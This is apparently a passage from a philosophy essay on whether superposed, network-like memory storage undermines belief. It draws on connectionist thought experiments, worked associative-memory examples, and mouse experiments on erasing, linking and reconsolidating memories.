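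The way people report beliefs would be the most obvious evidence for separate storage, but it does not show in what form the believer has the information. People report a belief by attaching a whole sentence to a verb, as in "David believes that the sand is hot". Someone can say this after watching David's face on the beach, and it could be true if David were a small child or a chimpanzee. People also distinguish seeing a boat from seeing that a boat is approaching, and nobody infers from this that humans have two visual systems. Introspection is no better evidence. Bogdan reports that his own spontaneous thinking is mostly loose and half-formed, and that he finds sentence-like order in it mainly when he puts it into words.

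Martin Davies gave a different argument that network models lead to eliminativism, which Egan also discusses. A woman who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can work out that both are unmarried, and common sense attributes both inferences to her grasp of one concept. Davies held that a single inner state must therefore be involved in both inferences. Distributed networks typically have no such state. In one well-known model, the pattern for coffee in a cup differs somewhat from the pattern for coffee in a jar. Egan replies that common sense requires only the shared ability. In her view, philosophers got the requirement of a shared inner state from the theory that the mind is a computer and mistook it for common sense.

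In *Connectionism isn't magic*, Clapin (1991) likewise argues that a theorist who cannot find symbols in a network need not discard folk psychology, because the network may supplement a theory that includes beliefs.

These arguments make it very doubtful that common sense contains a theory of storage. They are less effective against Ramsey and colleagues, who started from what people say about Henry and Clouseau. Egan grants that common sense is committed to those judgements. If they are true, something about Henry must let him lose one belief and keep the others. Saying that the brain manages this somehow doesn't answer the eliminativist, who argues that a store like Network A could not do so.

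### Separate causes in a shared store

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel took the 1990 argument to assume that whenever the units and connections encoding one item are active, every other item encoded in them is active too. They presented a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single item.

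The network with two weights, which is not their example, shows how the assumption can fail. The component (2, 2) of its weights stores the first item and the component (1, −1) stores the second, so one can calculate how much each adds to the output for any input.

| Input | Added by the first item | Added by the second item | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
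| (2, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The network uses both weights every time, but only the first item affects the first output, only the second item affects the second, and both affect the third. By common sense, the same three possibilities exist for Clouseau's two beliefs.

Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that their model has causally discrete features and distributed features, but none that are truly both. He was more inclined to agree with them about whether different networks that "know" the same thing could have enough in common to support general laws.

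One could make the same complaint about the two-weight network. One could record how much of each pattern the weights contain, 2 of (1, 1) and 1 of (1, −1), instead of listing the weights themselves. Each item then has its own number, and nothing overlaps.

The complaint is fair but does little to help the eliminativist, because the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out might look much like the one in this example. Inspecting the weights one at a time would not reveal such a code, though it would be easy to find for someone who knew which combinations to measure. The example does not show that large networks or brains have a suitable combination for each thing they know.

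### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists deny that belief depends on a hidden code, so they don't need to search for one. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) holds that believing there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to act and react as someone with that belief typically would. Such a person will go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and readily conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so she still has the belief if she hides it from a thirsty guest.

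This idea of a disposition is richer than the one Ramsey and colleagues considered in 1990, which was Network A's tendency to produce one activation pattern for one sentence. For Schwitzgebel, belief requires a whole profile of behaviour, feeling and thought. On his view, a man who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent does not fully believe it unless he also lives accordingly.

Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns a visitor from space whose mind works in some unknown way. The visitor says there is beer in the fridge, thinks so in inner speech, goes there when it wants one, and is surprised when the beer is gone. Schwitzgebel says that this is enough for us to count the visitor as believing there is beer in the fridge, whatever its inner workings. The case is persuasive because people have always attributed beliefs to one another without knowing how brains store anything.

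Schwitzgebel (2025) also argues that storage of separate beliefs is probably too simple a picture of the human mind. The claims he rejects include Presence and Discreteness. Presence is the claim that a belief normally requires a representation with exactly that content somewhere in the mind. Discreteness is the claim that such a representation is normally either present or absent.

Both claims fit ordinary cases poorly. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, asks which of many nearly equivalent representations a person has stored, and which of them caused a given action. Before his nap, Henry believed that his keys were in the refrigerator, that they were in the kitchen, and that they were somewhere cold. If he had gone to fetch them, it would be odd to insist that exactly one of these stored sentences caused him to go. Discreteness also fits badly with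 gradual forgetting. A man may forget an old acquaintance's name over decades, first failing to recall it and later failing even to recognise it, and the belief need not have disappeared on any particular day.

Representational drift and synapse turnover are a difficulty for premise 1 but not for a dispositionalist. The person would have answered the same question in the same way throughout, so the disposition lasts even if no particular set of synapses does.

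Schwitzgebel has sometimes allowed that storage could matter to belief. In 2016, in *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the structure that people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. By 2022 he thought that such a discovery would weaken his case without necessarily destroying it. This matters for the parity argument because premise 1 is false if storage could never matter to belief, but only unproven if scientists merely know too little about storage to define belief by it. In the second case, future research could support the premise.

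### The case for stored beliefs

The main rival view is representationalism, on which believing something means having a stored mental representation of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense that a computer stores data, and that these representations have parts, much as sentences do.

They argue first that dispositions cannot explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A glass does not break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to act needs a mental event to trigger it and something in the person to underlie it. If that something is neural, they say, a belief corresponds to no brain area or kind of brain state, only to an enormous list of unrelated states. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, and the dispositionalist has conceded that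 beliefs depend on them.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that dispositions can help with prediction and understanding, but not that they explain the mechanism. That is a good reason for psychologists to look for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that a person needs one particular mechanism to have a belief. Fragility is also a disposition, and glass, eggshell and dry pasta have it for different reasons. Calling something fragile still helps to predict what will happen when it falls, and the search for what makes glass brittle doesn't show that only glass can be fragile.

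In one experiment they cite, people sort cards faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, so how people represent the task makes a difference. In another experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then responded faster to an 8 after being shown a 3 too briefly to notice, but an unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. This suggests that people draw simple inferences automatically, and that the inferences depend on the form of the sentence.

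These are good reasons to think that active thoughts have structure. But the participants had only just received the instruction or the sentence, so neither experiment provides much evidence about beliefs people have held for years. A system could store many beliefs in the same connections and still produce structured thoughts when it used those beliefs.

Other evidence concerns beliefs over time. In a 1959 experiment, people did a dull task for a while and then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 justified the lie, whereas people paid $1 could keep thinking well of themselves only by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard this as one of many laws about how beliefs change, and they think only real inner states could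 obey such laws. Later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind have had mixed results. Even if the laws are sound, they show that belief depends on lasting inner states without showing that each belief has its own.

Response times might distinguish what people store from what they work out. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets should take longer to confirm that there are fewer than 127, because she has to infer it, than to confirm that there are eight. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rightly treat this as something psychologists can test. But a network with distributed storage might also respond faster to a sentence it had been trained on than to a new one. A difference in speed would therefore show that she had learned the two facts differently, but not whether she stored either one separately.

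Their best evidence is that people can hold contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such cases by supposing that people store beliefs in separate fragments and use different fragments on different occasions. If so, some beliefs can be active while others are not, which is part of functional discreteness. But a fragment may contain many beliefs, and these could still be thoroughly mixed together.

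The two sides also disagree about whether the common-sense or the scientific idea of belief matters. Schwitzgebel discusses a mother who insists that her son does not smoke marijuana but grows suspicious when he comes home with red eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that she believes her son smokes it or to deny that she does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she believes both that he smokes it and that he does not, in different fragments. They admit that a scientifically respectable version of their view "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. Psychology may well need stored states of this kind, but they may differ considerably from beliefs as common sense conceives them, which are the beliefs that eliminativists say do not exist.

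### Clouseau's reasons

Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding the belief in the network. Stich's reply, *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), which was published with Clark's paper, describes the proposal. Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, a man who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but he would still have called without the belief that cats have fur.

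Stich replied that Clark's test fails when someone has a second reason available. Suppose Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying because he remembers that the morning train is out of service. He also knows that the hotel is closed but doesn't think of it. If he had not known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test therefore implies that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion, although by hypothesis it did. Such cases are common, since people often have several good reasons for a conclusion.

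A dispositionalist can give a better answer by looking at what went through Clouseau's mind. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) distinguishes a standing belief, which is a disposition, from an occurrent judgement, which is an event. If the thought that the train was not running occurred to Clouseau and led him to his conclusion, he reasoned from his belief about the train. His belief about the hotel was a disposition he had no occasion to exercise. This answer requires separate thoughts but not separate storage, and even the eliminativist's argument allows for occurrent thoughts.

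It works only when the relevant thought occurs. Experienced detectives often see that someone is lying before they can say why, and the experiment with the unnoticed 3 suggests that people can draw inferences without being aware of a premise. For these cases, a dispositionalist can ask more detailed questions than Clark did. Would Clouseau have reached his conclusion more slowly without the belief about the train? Would he have hesitated if the butler had at once produced proof that the train was running? Would proof that the hotel was open have left him unmoved? If all three answers are yes, he was relying on his belief about the train.

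This seems the wrong place to demand certainty, since ordinary people ask much the same questions when they want to know someone's real reason.

Ordinary observers also cannot always tell which belief a person used to reach a conclusion. Either of two beliefs might have led Clouseau to his conclusion equally quickly, and he might have defended it with whichever reason occurred to him first. A dispositionalist then has to say that there is no fact about which belief he used.

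Having no answer about which belief a person acted on does not matter when the beliefs differ only slightly, as with Henry's beliefs that his keys were in the refrigerator and that they were somewhere cold. It does matter when the reasons are very different, as with the employer who may have dismissed a woman for poor work or for being pregnant. However, Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that there is generally an answer in such cases, so a few cases without one would not contradict common sense.

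Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could fairly ask what makes the detailed answers true. If Clouseau would have hesitated over the train but not the hotel, something in him must have been responding to the train in particular. The dispositionalist should accept this, and with it that information about the train and the hotel must be able to have separate effects when Clouseau uses it. The two-weight network meets that condition with shared weights, so Clouseau's case does not require a separate store for each belief.

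### Stich's doubts about reference

By 1991 Stich no longer thought that arguments of this kind could settle whether beliefs exist. Even if eliminativists show that common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, they cannot conclude that there are none without a theory of reference, which explains what connects a word to the things it stands for.

On a simple description theory, a word refers to whatever fits nearly everything in people's theory about it. If nothing does, the word refers to nothing. This makes eliminativism easy to defend, but it also implies that most of what theories describe does not exist, because most theories contain mistakes. On a causal-historical theory, a word's reference depends on how the word came into use and passed from speaker to speaker. If the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a real man who never met a great fish, "Jonah" still refers to that man.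 Beliefs could then exist even if people were wrong about almost everything they believed about them, but the same might be true of phlogiston.

In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon hoped for a theory between these two, but a year later Stich called this a mistake. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, and he thought people lack clear intuitions about whether a term refers when the theory it belongs to turns out to be seriously wrong. He suggested taking a term from a theory one accepts, imagining that the theory's claims prove false one by one, and asking at each step whether the term still refers to anything. He reported that most people who tried this ended up with no clear view. If he was right, the more wrong common sense turns out to be about beliefs, the less likely it is that the question of whether beliefs exist has an answer.

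Stich admitted that he did not have the data to establish this, and an informal exercise is weak evidence. His second argument does not depend on that exercise. Many relations could connect words with things, and reference is only the one that people's intuitions happen to favour. Even if "believes" referred to nothing, some similar relation would still connect it to many people, and he saw no reason to care which relation was called "reference".

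Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, separate four claims that eliminativists tend to make together: that "belief" is a term in a common-sense theory, that the theory is seriously mistaken, that a mature science will not mention beliefs, and that beliefs do not exist. They point out that on some readings folk psychology makes no claims, so it cannot be false. Bogdan comes close to such a reading, since he regards folk psychology as a skill people use to interpret one another.

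Stich's doubts count against confident defenders of belief as much as against eliminativists, because both need to know what "belief" refers to. His doubts do not affect the questions about memory, such as whether Henry can forget one fact and keep the rest, because those questions do not depend on any theory of reference.

### The parity argument without the storage requirement

If this view of belief is right, premise 1 should say only that a person with a standing belief has a lasting pattern of dispositions that fits the belief. Human memory could then be as thoroughly superposed as Network A, and people would still have beliefs. By the same reasoning, the fact that a network stores everything in the same connections would not be enough to show that it lacks beliefs.

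Network A would still not believe that dogs have fur. It has a lasting tendency to answer "true" to one string of digits, but it cannot look for a dog, be surprised by a hairless one, or conclude anything from its answer. Other requirements may rule out more capable systems. Egan's minimalism requires that a believer's own inner states cause its behaviour. Clark required a believer to grasp the concepts involved and to have a conscious mental life. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, holds that believing something is feeling convinced of it, or being disposed to feel that way. Someone who accepts one of these requirements can consistently say, for reasons unrelated to storage, that people have beliefs and a particular network does not.

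Any version of the view must still account for Henry's case. For a dispositionalist, forgetting where the keys are means losing one group of dispositions, including the disposition to go to the refrigerator to get them, while keeping the rest. If human memories were so entangled that no such group could change without disturbing unrelated ones, Henry could not forget only where the keys are, however philosophers defined belief.

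## Whether one memory can be removed when many share the same connections

Finding out whether Henry could lose one memory alone requires removing a memory and checking what happens to the others, not just measuring how much they share. This is easy in an artificial memory small enough to work out on paper, and researchers in Japan have done it in mice with two fear memories stored in many of the same neurons. Both cases count against premise 2 of the parity argument, that a superposed store contains no functionally discrete states, although the mouse experiment tests that premise less directly than it seems to.

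### Two patterns in sixteen weights

An associative memory is a network that returns a stored pattern when it receives all or part of that pattern. Suppose one has four units, and each sends a connection to every unit, including itself, which makes sixteen weights. A pattern gives each unit a value of 1 or −1. The two patterns to store are

*a* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1).

To store *a*, one takes each pair of units, multiplies their values in *a*, and adds the product to the weight between them. Units with the same value get 1, and units with opposite values get −1. Mathematicians call the full table of sixteen products the outer product of *a* with itself. The rule resembles Hebb's idea that neurons active together strengthen their connections. Once the network has stored both patterns, the weight between units *i* and *j* is

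*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ*b*ⱼ.

In the table below, the first number in each sum comes from *a* and the second from *b*.

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 | From unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| To unit 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| To unit 3 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| To unit 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

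Both patterns contribute to every weight, so the storage could hardly be more superposed. Even the zeros are places where two contributions cancel.

To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights and adds the results. It then takes the value 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the network receives *a*, the totals are (4, 4, −4, −4), which gives *a*. When it receives *b*, they are (4, −4, 4, −4), which gives *b*. The network can also fill in a missing value. If the cue is (1, 1, −1, 0), the totals are (2, 4, −4, −2), and the network returns the whole of *a*.

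Subtracting the outer product of *b* removes it from the network, and raises or lowers each of the sixteen weights by 1. The network still responds to *a* with (4, 4, −4, −4), but every total for *b* is now zero, so the network gives no response to *b*. Someone who compared the weights before and after would find differences everywhere, as Ramsey and colleagues did with Networks A and B, and might conclude that no particular item had been removed.

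One can also calculate how much each memory adds to any output. For a cue *x*, the totals are

(*a*·*x*)*a* + (*b*·*x*)*b*,

where *a*·*x* means multiplying *a* and *x* entry by entry and adding the products. It measures how well the cue matches the memory.

| Cue | Added by *a* | Added by *b* | Totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4*a* | 0 | (4, 4, −4, −4) | *a* |
| *b* | 0 | 4*b* | (4, −4, 4, −4) | *b* |
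| (1, 1, −1, 0) | 3*a* | −*b* | (2, 4, −4, −2) | *a* |
| (1, 0, 0, −1) | 2*a* | 2*b* | (4, 0, 0, −4) | Units 2 and 3 undecided |

The last cue gives only the two values on which the patterns agree, and both memories contribute equally. When the cue is a complete pattern, only one memory contributes, as in the two-weight network.

### What happens when the patterns are similar

This works so neatly because *a* and *b* do not overlap, in the sense that *a*·*b* is zero. The pattern *c* = (1, 1, 1, −1) differs from *a* only at the third unit, and *a*·*c* is 2. Suppose the network stores *a* and *c* instead. Given *a*, the totals are

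4*a* + 2*c* = (6, 6, −2, −6),

and given *c* they are (6, 6, 2, −6). The network still recalls both patterns correctly. But at the third unit, the only one that tells them apart, the size of the total has fallen from 4 to 2, and each memory now contributes to the recall of the other.

More training on *c* would make recall of *a* worse. If the network stores *c* three times, the totals for *a* become (10, 10, 2, −10), and the network returns *c* instead. But *a*'s contribution is still in the weights, and subtracting the three copies of *c* makes *a* recallable again. As with the amnesic mice that remembered their fear under light, failure to recall a memory doesn't show that it is lost.

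Subtracting *c* exactly once from a network that stored it once leaves *a* intact, but the network then responds to *c* with *a*. In the same way, a person who has forgotten one of two similar dinners may mistake a photograph of it for one of the other.

Subtracting the wrong amount also does more damage when memories are similar. If a network stored *a* and *b* once each, subtracting *b* three times does not change recall of *a*. If it stored *a* and *c* instead, subtracting *c* three times changes the totals for *a* to (0, 0, −8, 0), and three of its four values are lost. Researchers who weaken synapses in a brain cannot calculate the right amount in advance, so they should find dissimilar memories much easier to separate.

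The number of units also limits how many patterns can avoid overlapping. With four units the maximum is four, and a network that stores all four ends up connecting each unit only to itself. It then returns every cue unchanged and can no longer fill in a missing value.

### Why backpropagation allows no such subtraction

In the associative memory, a pattern adds the same sixteen numbers regardless of what the network has already stored. In backpropagation, however, the size and direction of each change depend on the network's current error. Suppose a network has learned that cats have fur and, because the codes overlap, already gives nearly the right answer for dogs. Training it on "dogs have fur" then changes the connections very little. If it learns the sentences in the opposite order, the one about dogs changes them a great deal. So the sentence about dogs doesn't contribute a fixed set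 of numbers.

One could record every change the computer made while training on a sentence and subtract them all at the end. This would usually fail too, because the computer calculated each later change for a network that already contained the earlier ones.

Hidden units make it harder to separate the effects of different items. Suppose a hidden unit switches on only when its total input exceeds 1, and training on two items has raised that input by 0.6 each. Together they switch the unit on, but removing either switches it off, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the unit's effect came from each. In the four-unit network, one can read off each item's contribution before any unit takes its final value, but in a network with hidden layers, later units receive only the outputs of earlier ones.

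A trained network may still be able to lose one item without losing others. Someone has to search for a change that removes that item and then test the others, as engineers do when they edit single facts in language models.

Like the two-weight network, the four-unit network is a counterexample to premise 2 as a general claim. An eliminativist could adopt a narrower premise about networks trained like Network A, but would then have to show that human memory resembles those networks in particular. If synapses strengthen mainly when the neurons they connect are active together, the brain may learn in a way that is closer to adding outer products than to Network A's training.

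### Two fears in the same neurons

Kareem Abdou and others in Kaoru Inokuchi's laboratory at the University of Toyama tried to remove one of two overlapping memories from mice. JST (2018), the Japanese science agency that funded the work, describes three steps.

The researchers first looked for a way to erase a single memory completely. Mice learned that a 7 kHz tone came before a shock. This learning depends on synapses in the lateral amygdala, which receives axons from the auditory cortex and from a sound relay deeper in the brain. After the mice heard the tone again and froze, they received one of three injections: salt water, anisomycin, or anisomycin with tat-beclin, a substance that makes cells break down and recycle some of their own components. Anisomycin alone weakened the fear, and the combination abolished it.

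They then used light to activate the axons of neurons that had taken part in the learning. Mice that had received salt water or anisomycin alone froze, but mice that had received both drugs did not. The result for anisomycin alone agrees with Ryan's experiment, in which light brought back a memory that the same drug had made inaccessible. In the mice that had received both drugs, the synapses had returned to their original strength, and the memory appeared to be gone from that pathway.

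In notes titled after the paper they cover, *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Schaeffer (2021) adds that the mice given both drugs still froze no more than untrained mice about a month later. But the fear returned in mice whose synapses the researchers had strengthened again with light. This recovery does not show that the brain had kept the memory, because the light acted on axons that the researchers had labelled when the mice first learned, and those labels determined which synapses were strengthened.

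In the second step, mice learned to fear two tones, 7 kHz and 2 kHz, five hours apart. Many of the same neurons in the amygdala were active for both tones, but different neurons were active for each in the auditory cortex. According to Schaeffer, the overlap in the amygdala was larger than in mice that learned the two fears 24 hours apart.

Some mice received the two drugs after recalling the first tone and salt water after recalling the second, and others had the reverse. Each group lost only the fear it had recalled just before receiving the drugs. The reversal rules out the possibility that one fear was weaker and would have disappeared first under any treatment.

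In the third step, the researchers used a pattern of light instead of drugs to weaken the synapses specific to the 7 kHz memory. The mice stopped freezing at the 7 kHz tone but still froze at the other. In an *Erratum*, the researchers later replaced an image that they had used twice by mistake. The mistake did not affect the measurements.

The mice's two fear memories used separate connections, unlike the memories in the four-unit network. The two fears shared neurons in the amygdala, but the memory of each tone depended on different synapses on those neurons.

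The experiment is still a problem for the parity argument on either meaning of "superposed". If memories are superposed when they share neurons, then these two memories were superposed, yet a mouse could lose one without losing the other, so premise 2 is false. If memories are superposed only when they share connections, then these two were not superposed, and premise 3 is false of them.

Two other experiments also changed memories by way of their synapses:

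- *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, a review, describes work by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues, who put a light-sensitive protein into recently strengthened synapses in the cortex. Their animals learned to balance on a rotating rod. Light then destroyed the synapses that this training had strengthened, and the animals lost the skill but could still do a different task they had learned earlier.
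- Nabavi and colleagues, whose work appears in *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction*, gave animals an artificial fear by pairing a shock with light on the sound pathway into the amygdala. They switched the fear off by weakening the synapses and on again by strengthening them. They did not check whether other memories survived.

The rotating-rod experiment involved a skill and a different part of the brain, so separate loss is not limited to memories of tones and shocks. However, in all these experiments, the memories that survived were fairly easy to tell apart from the ones that were lost. The two tones in the Toyama experiment were nearly two octaves apart, so they were more like *a* and *b* than like *a* and *c*. Tones of 7 and 7.5 kHz would presumably activate many of the same neurons in the auditory cortex, so the researchers might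 not have been able to weaken one memory's synapses without weakening the other's.

### Cells that link two memories

If two memories can share neurons without needing the same synapses, the shared neurons may have another function. Yokose, Suzuki and colleagues (2017) found that these neurons can link one memory to another (*Overlapping memory trace indispensable for linking, but not recalling, individual memories*).

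The mice learned to avoid a saccharin drink because an injection made them ill after they drank it, and they separately learned to fear a tone. In three later sessions, the tone sounded whenever a mouse licked the saccharin. Afterwards, saccharin alone made the mice freeze, which is not how mice normally react to a bad taste. Of the amygdala cells active when the mice recalled either memory, 15.2 percent were active for both, compared with 9.1 percent in mice that received saccharin without the tone during those sessions.

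Yokose and colleagues then labelled the cells that were active for both memories and silenced them with light. The mice no longer froze after drinking saccharin, but they still avoided it and still froze at the tone. When the light was off, saccharin made them freeze again. The link therefore depended on the shared cells, but the mice could recall each memory without them. This might be expected, because most of the cells in each memory were not shared.

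Another result from the same study points the other way. The researchers injected anisomycin into the amygdala just after the mice had tasted saccharin. In mice that had not linked the taste and tone memories, this damaged only the taste memory. In mice that had linked them, it also damaged the fear of the tone, even though they had not just heard it. Most likely, the saccharin had reactivated both memories, exposing both to the drug. Memories that start out separate can therefore become harder to remove separately once an animal has often recalled them together.

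Timing alone can also link two memories. Sehgal, Almeida Filho and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex*, studied a region at the back of the cortex that helps animals remember places. When mice explored two boxes five hours apart, the sets of neurons active in each box overlapped more than when the visits were seven days apart. A mouse that later receives a shock in one of two boxes it visited close together in time tends to fear the other too.

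The same stretches of dendrite were also more likely to be active in both boxes when the visits were five hours apart, and new clusters of spines grew on the same stretches after each visit. So memories can share dendritic branches as well as cells. Whether they also share synapses is unknown, and Sehgal and colleagues think different synaptic changes on the same branch may keep linked memories distinct.

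They also got mice to link visits to two boxes made two days apart, which mice do not normally do. On the day between, they used light to reactivate the neurons from the first box. After a shock in the second box, these mice froze more in both boxes than in a new one, whereas control mice froze more only in the second. Activating a random set of neurons had no such effect.

A new memory can also become linked to one formed days earlier. In *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, mice explored a harmless box and received a shock in another box two days later. Mice given a strong shock became more afraid of the first box than of a new one, but mice given a weak shock did not.

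*Engram mechanisms of memory linking and identity* (Choucry, Nomoto and Inokuchi, 2024) summarises research of this kind as showing that linked memories keep their individual identities. That is fair if identity means that an animal can still recall each memory, but less clear if it includes what each memory is about. A mouse that comes to fear a harmless box because of a shock elsewhere still remembers the box, but the box now means something different to it.

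### The same cells in two firing patterns

Shared cells can also keep information separate by firing in different combinations. In May 2026, researchers at New York University reported recording brain activity in six mice as they ran back and forth on a straight track with water at each end. According to NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems*, they recorded hundreds of neurons at once in CA3, CA1 and the retrosplenial cortex, the region Sehgal's group studied. Signals pass from CA3 to CA1 and on to the cortex.

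About one in four CA1 cells acted as a shared hub. These cells carried most of the signals arriving from CA3, and they fired in a different pattern when CA1 sent signals on to the cortex. They were also active during sleep, when the hippocampus replays patterns from the day.

The four-unit network shows how cells further along could tell two such patterns apart. All four units are equally active in *a* and in *b*. A cell that weights its inputs by (1, 1, −1, −1) receives a total of 4 from *a* and 0 from *b*, so it responds to *a* but not *b*. The patterns differ in how the units are active together, which a list of the active units would not show.

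The experiment separated incoming signals from outgoing ones while mice ran along one track. It did not compare two memories or remove either. NYU Langone Health goes further than this evidence when it presents the finding as a way for the brain to reuse cells for many memories without mixing them up. György Buzsáki, one of the senior researchers, warned against firm conclusions about the human brain or about behaviour outside the laboratory.

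### Separate loss and separate activity

Propositional modularity requires that beliefs can be lost separately, as in Henry's case, and that they can be active separately, as in Clouseau's. The Toyama experiment with two tones is good evidence that mice can lose one memory and keep another, even when the two share neurons.

The taste experiment limits this conclusion. Henry could lose closely related beliefs together, such as his beliefs about the unplugged phone, without contradicting common sense. But the saccharin and the tone were unrelated except that the mice had recalled them together. If human memory generally worked like that, people would often lose unrelated beliefs just because they had once thought of them at the same time. However, the drug affected a whole region of the amygdala, and ordinary forgetting may be much more selective.

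The evidence for separate activity is weaker. Mice that had lost their fear of one tone still froze at the other, so the second fear did not depend on the first, but the first may still have contributed while both were present. In the network that stored *a* and *c*, *a* could still be recalled after *c* was removed, even though *c* had been supplying part of the output. Removing *c* revealed its contribution by changing the totals from (6, 6, −2, −6) to (4, 4, −4, −4), while the recalled pattern stayed the same.

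Freezing is more like the recalled pattern than the totals, because a mouse may freeze just as much even if the signals behind its behaviour have changed. The two fears may also have affected each other, since Schaeffer reports that mice remembered the second tone better when they had learned the two fears five hours apart.

A better test would record the shared amygdala neurons while a mouse hears the 2 kHz tone, then weaken the synapses of the 7 kHz memory and record the same neurons during the 2 kHz tone again. If their response stayed the same, the 7 kHz memory had probably been inactive during the first recording. If their response changed but the mouse froze as much as before, the two memories would be separable in Henry's sense but not in Clouseau's.

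## Whether recalling a memory rewrites it

In the Toyama experiment, each mouse lost the fear it had recalled just before the injection and kept the other. The researchers played the tone first because recalling a memory seems to make it changeable for a few hours, after which the brain stabilises it again in a process called reconsolidation.

If the same thing happens in people, Henry may change his memory of where his keys are whenever he recalls it. That does not fit the picture of memory as a warehouse, where a belief is taken out for use and put back unchanged. But if recalling one memory does not open the others to change, the brain must contain something that can change separately, and according to premise 2 of the parity argument, a superposed store contains no such thing.

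### From recall to renewed stability

A new memory takes hours to become stable, and it does not last if a drug stops the brain from making proteins during that time. Reconsolidation appears to repeat part of this process after recall. In a rat that fears a tone, researchers think it goes like this:

1. The rat hears the tone and remembers the shock. In its amygdala, this activates NMDA receptors, molecules that help to start changes at synapses.
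2. Neurons break down some of the proteins that kept the relevant synapses stable. The rat can still remember, but the memory will fade unless the neurons replace those proteins.
3. The neurons make new proteins and probably return other receptors to the receiving side of the synapse.
4. Within about six hours the memory is stable again, and drugs that block protein production no longer harm it.

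An experiment in *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* supports this order. Just after a brief reminder, the researchers infused the amygdala with anisomycin (which blocks protein production), a drug that blocks protein breakdown, or both. Anisomycin alone weakened the memory the next day, but the combination did not, because without protein breakdown the neurons had nothing to replace.

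### The experiments of 1968 and 2000

In 1968 James Misanin, Ralph Miller and Donald Lewis taught thirsty rats to expect a foot shock after a burst of white noise. They judged the rats' fear by how readily the animals drank from a spout when they heard the noise. To disturb the memory, the researchers passed enough current through the rats' heads to cause a seizure.

*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* reports that a seizure immediately after training disrupted the rats' memory, as earlier research would have predicted, but a seizure a day later did not. When the rats heard the noise again just before the later seizure, however, it did disrupt the memory. Both groups had the same seizure a day after training, so the reminder must have made the difference.

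Another group tried and failed to repeat the result, and the idea stayed out of textbooks for decades, according to National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* (2013). Karim Nader revived it while working with Glenn Schafe in Joseph LeDoux's laboratory at New York University. In 2000 they reported that they had trained rats to fear a tone and infused anisomycin into the part of the amygdala that this learning depends on.

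| When the rats heard the tone again | When they received anisomycin | Fear of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day after training | Straight after the tone | Much weaker |
| 14 days after training | Straight after the tone | Much weaker |
| Not at all | Without any reminder | Normal |
| After training, as above | 6 hours after the tone | Normal |

*The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the rats were still as afraid as before four hours after the reminder and the drug, but that their fear had faded by 24 hours. So the drug had stopped the memory from lasting, without making the rats unable to hear the tone or freeze.

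Later experiments found the same pattern for other kinds of memory, including memories of places, objects and bad tastes. *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation* also lists exceptions. For example, blocking protein production after recall disrupted taste memories in the amygdala but not in the insular cortex. Blum, Runyan and Dash (2006), in *Inhibition of prefrontal protein synthesis following recall does not disrupt memory*, found a similar split within one kind of fear memory. Recall made the memory vulnerable in the hippocampus but not in the prefrontal cortex, although rats need both regions to form it. If a memory extends over several regions, recalling it may make only some parts of it open to change.

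### When recall changes nothing

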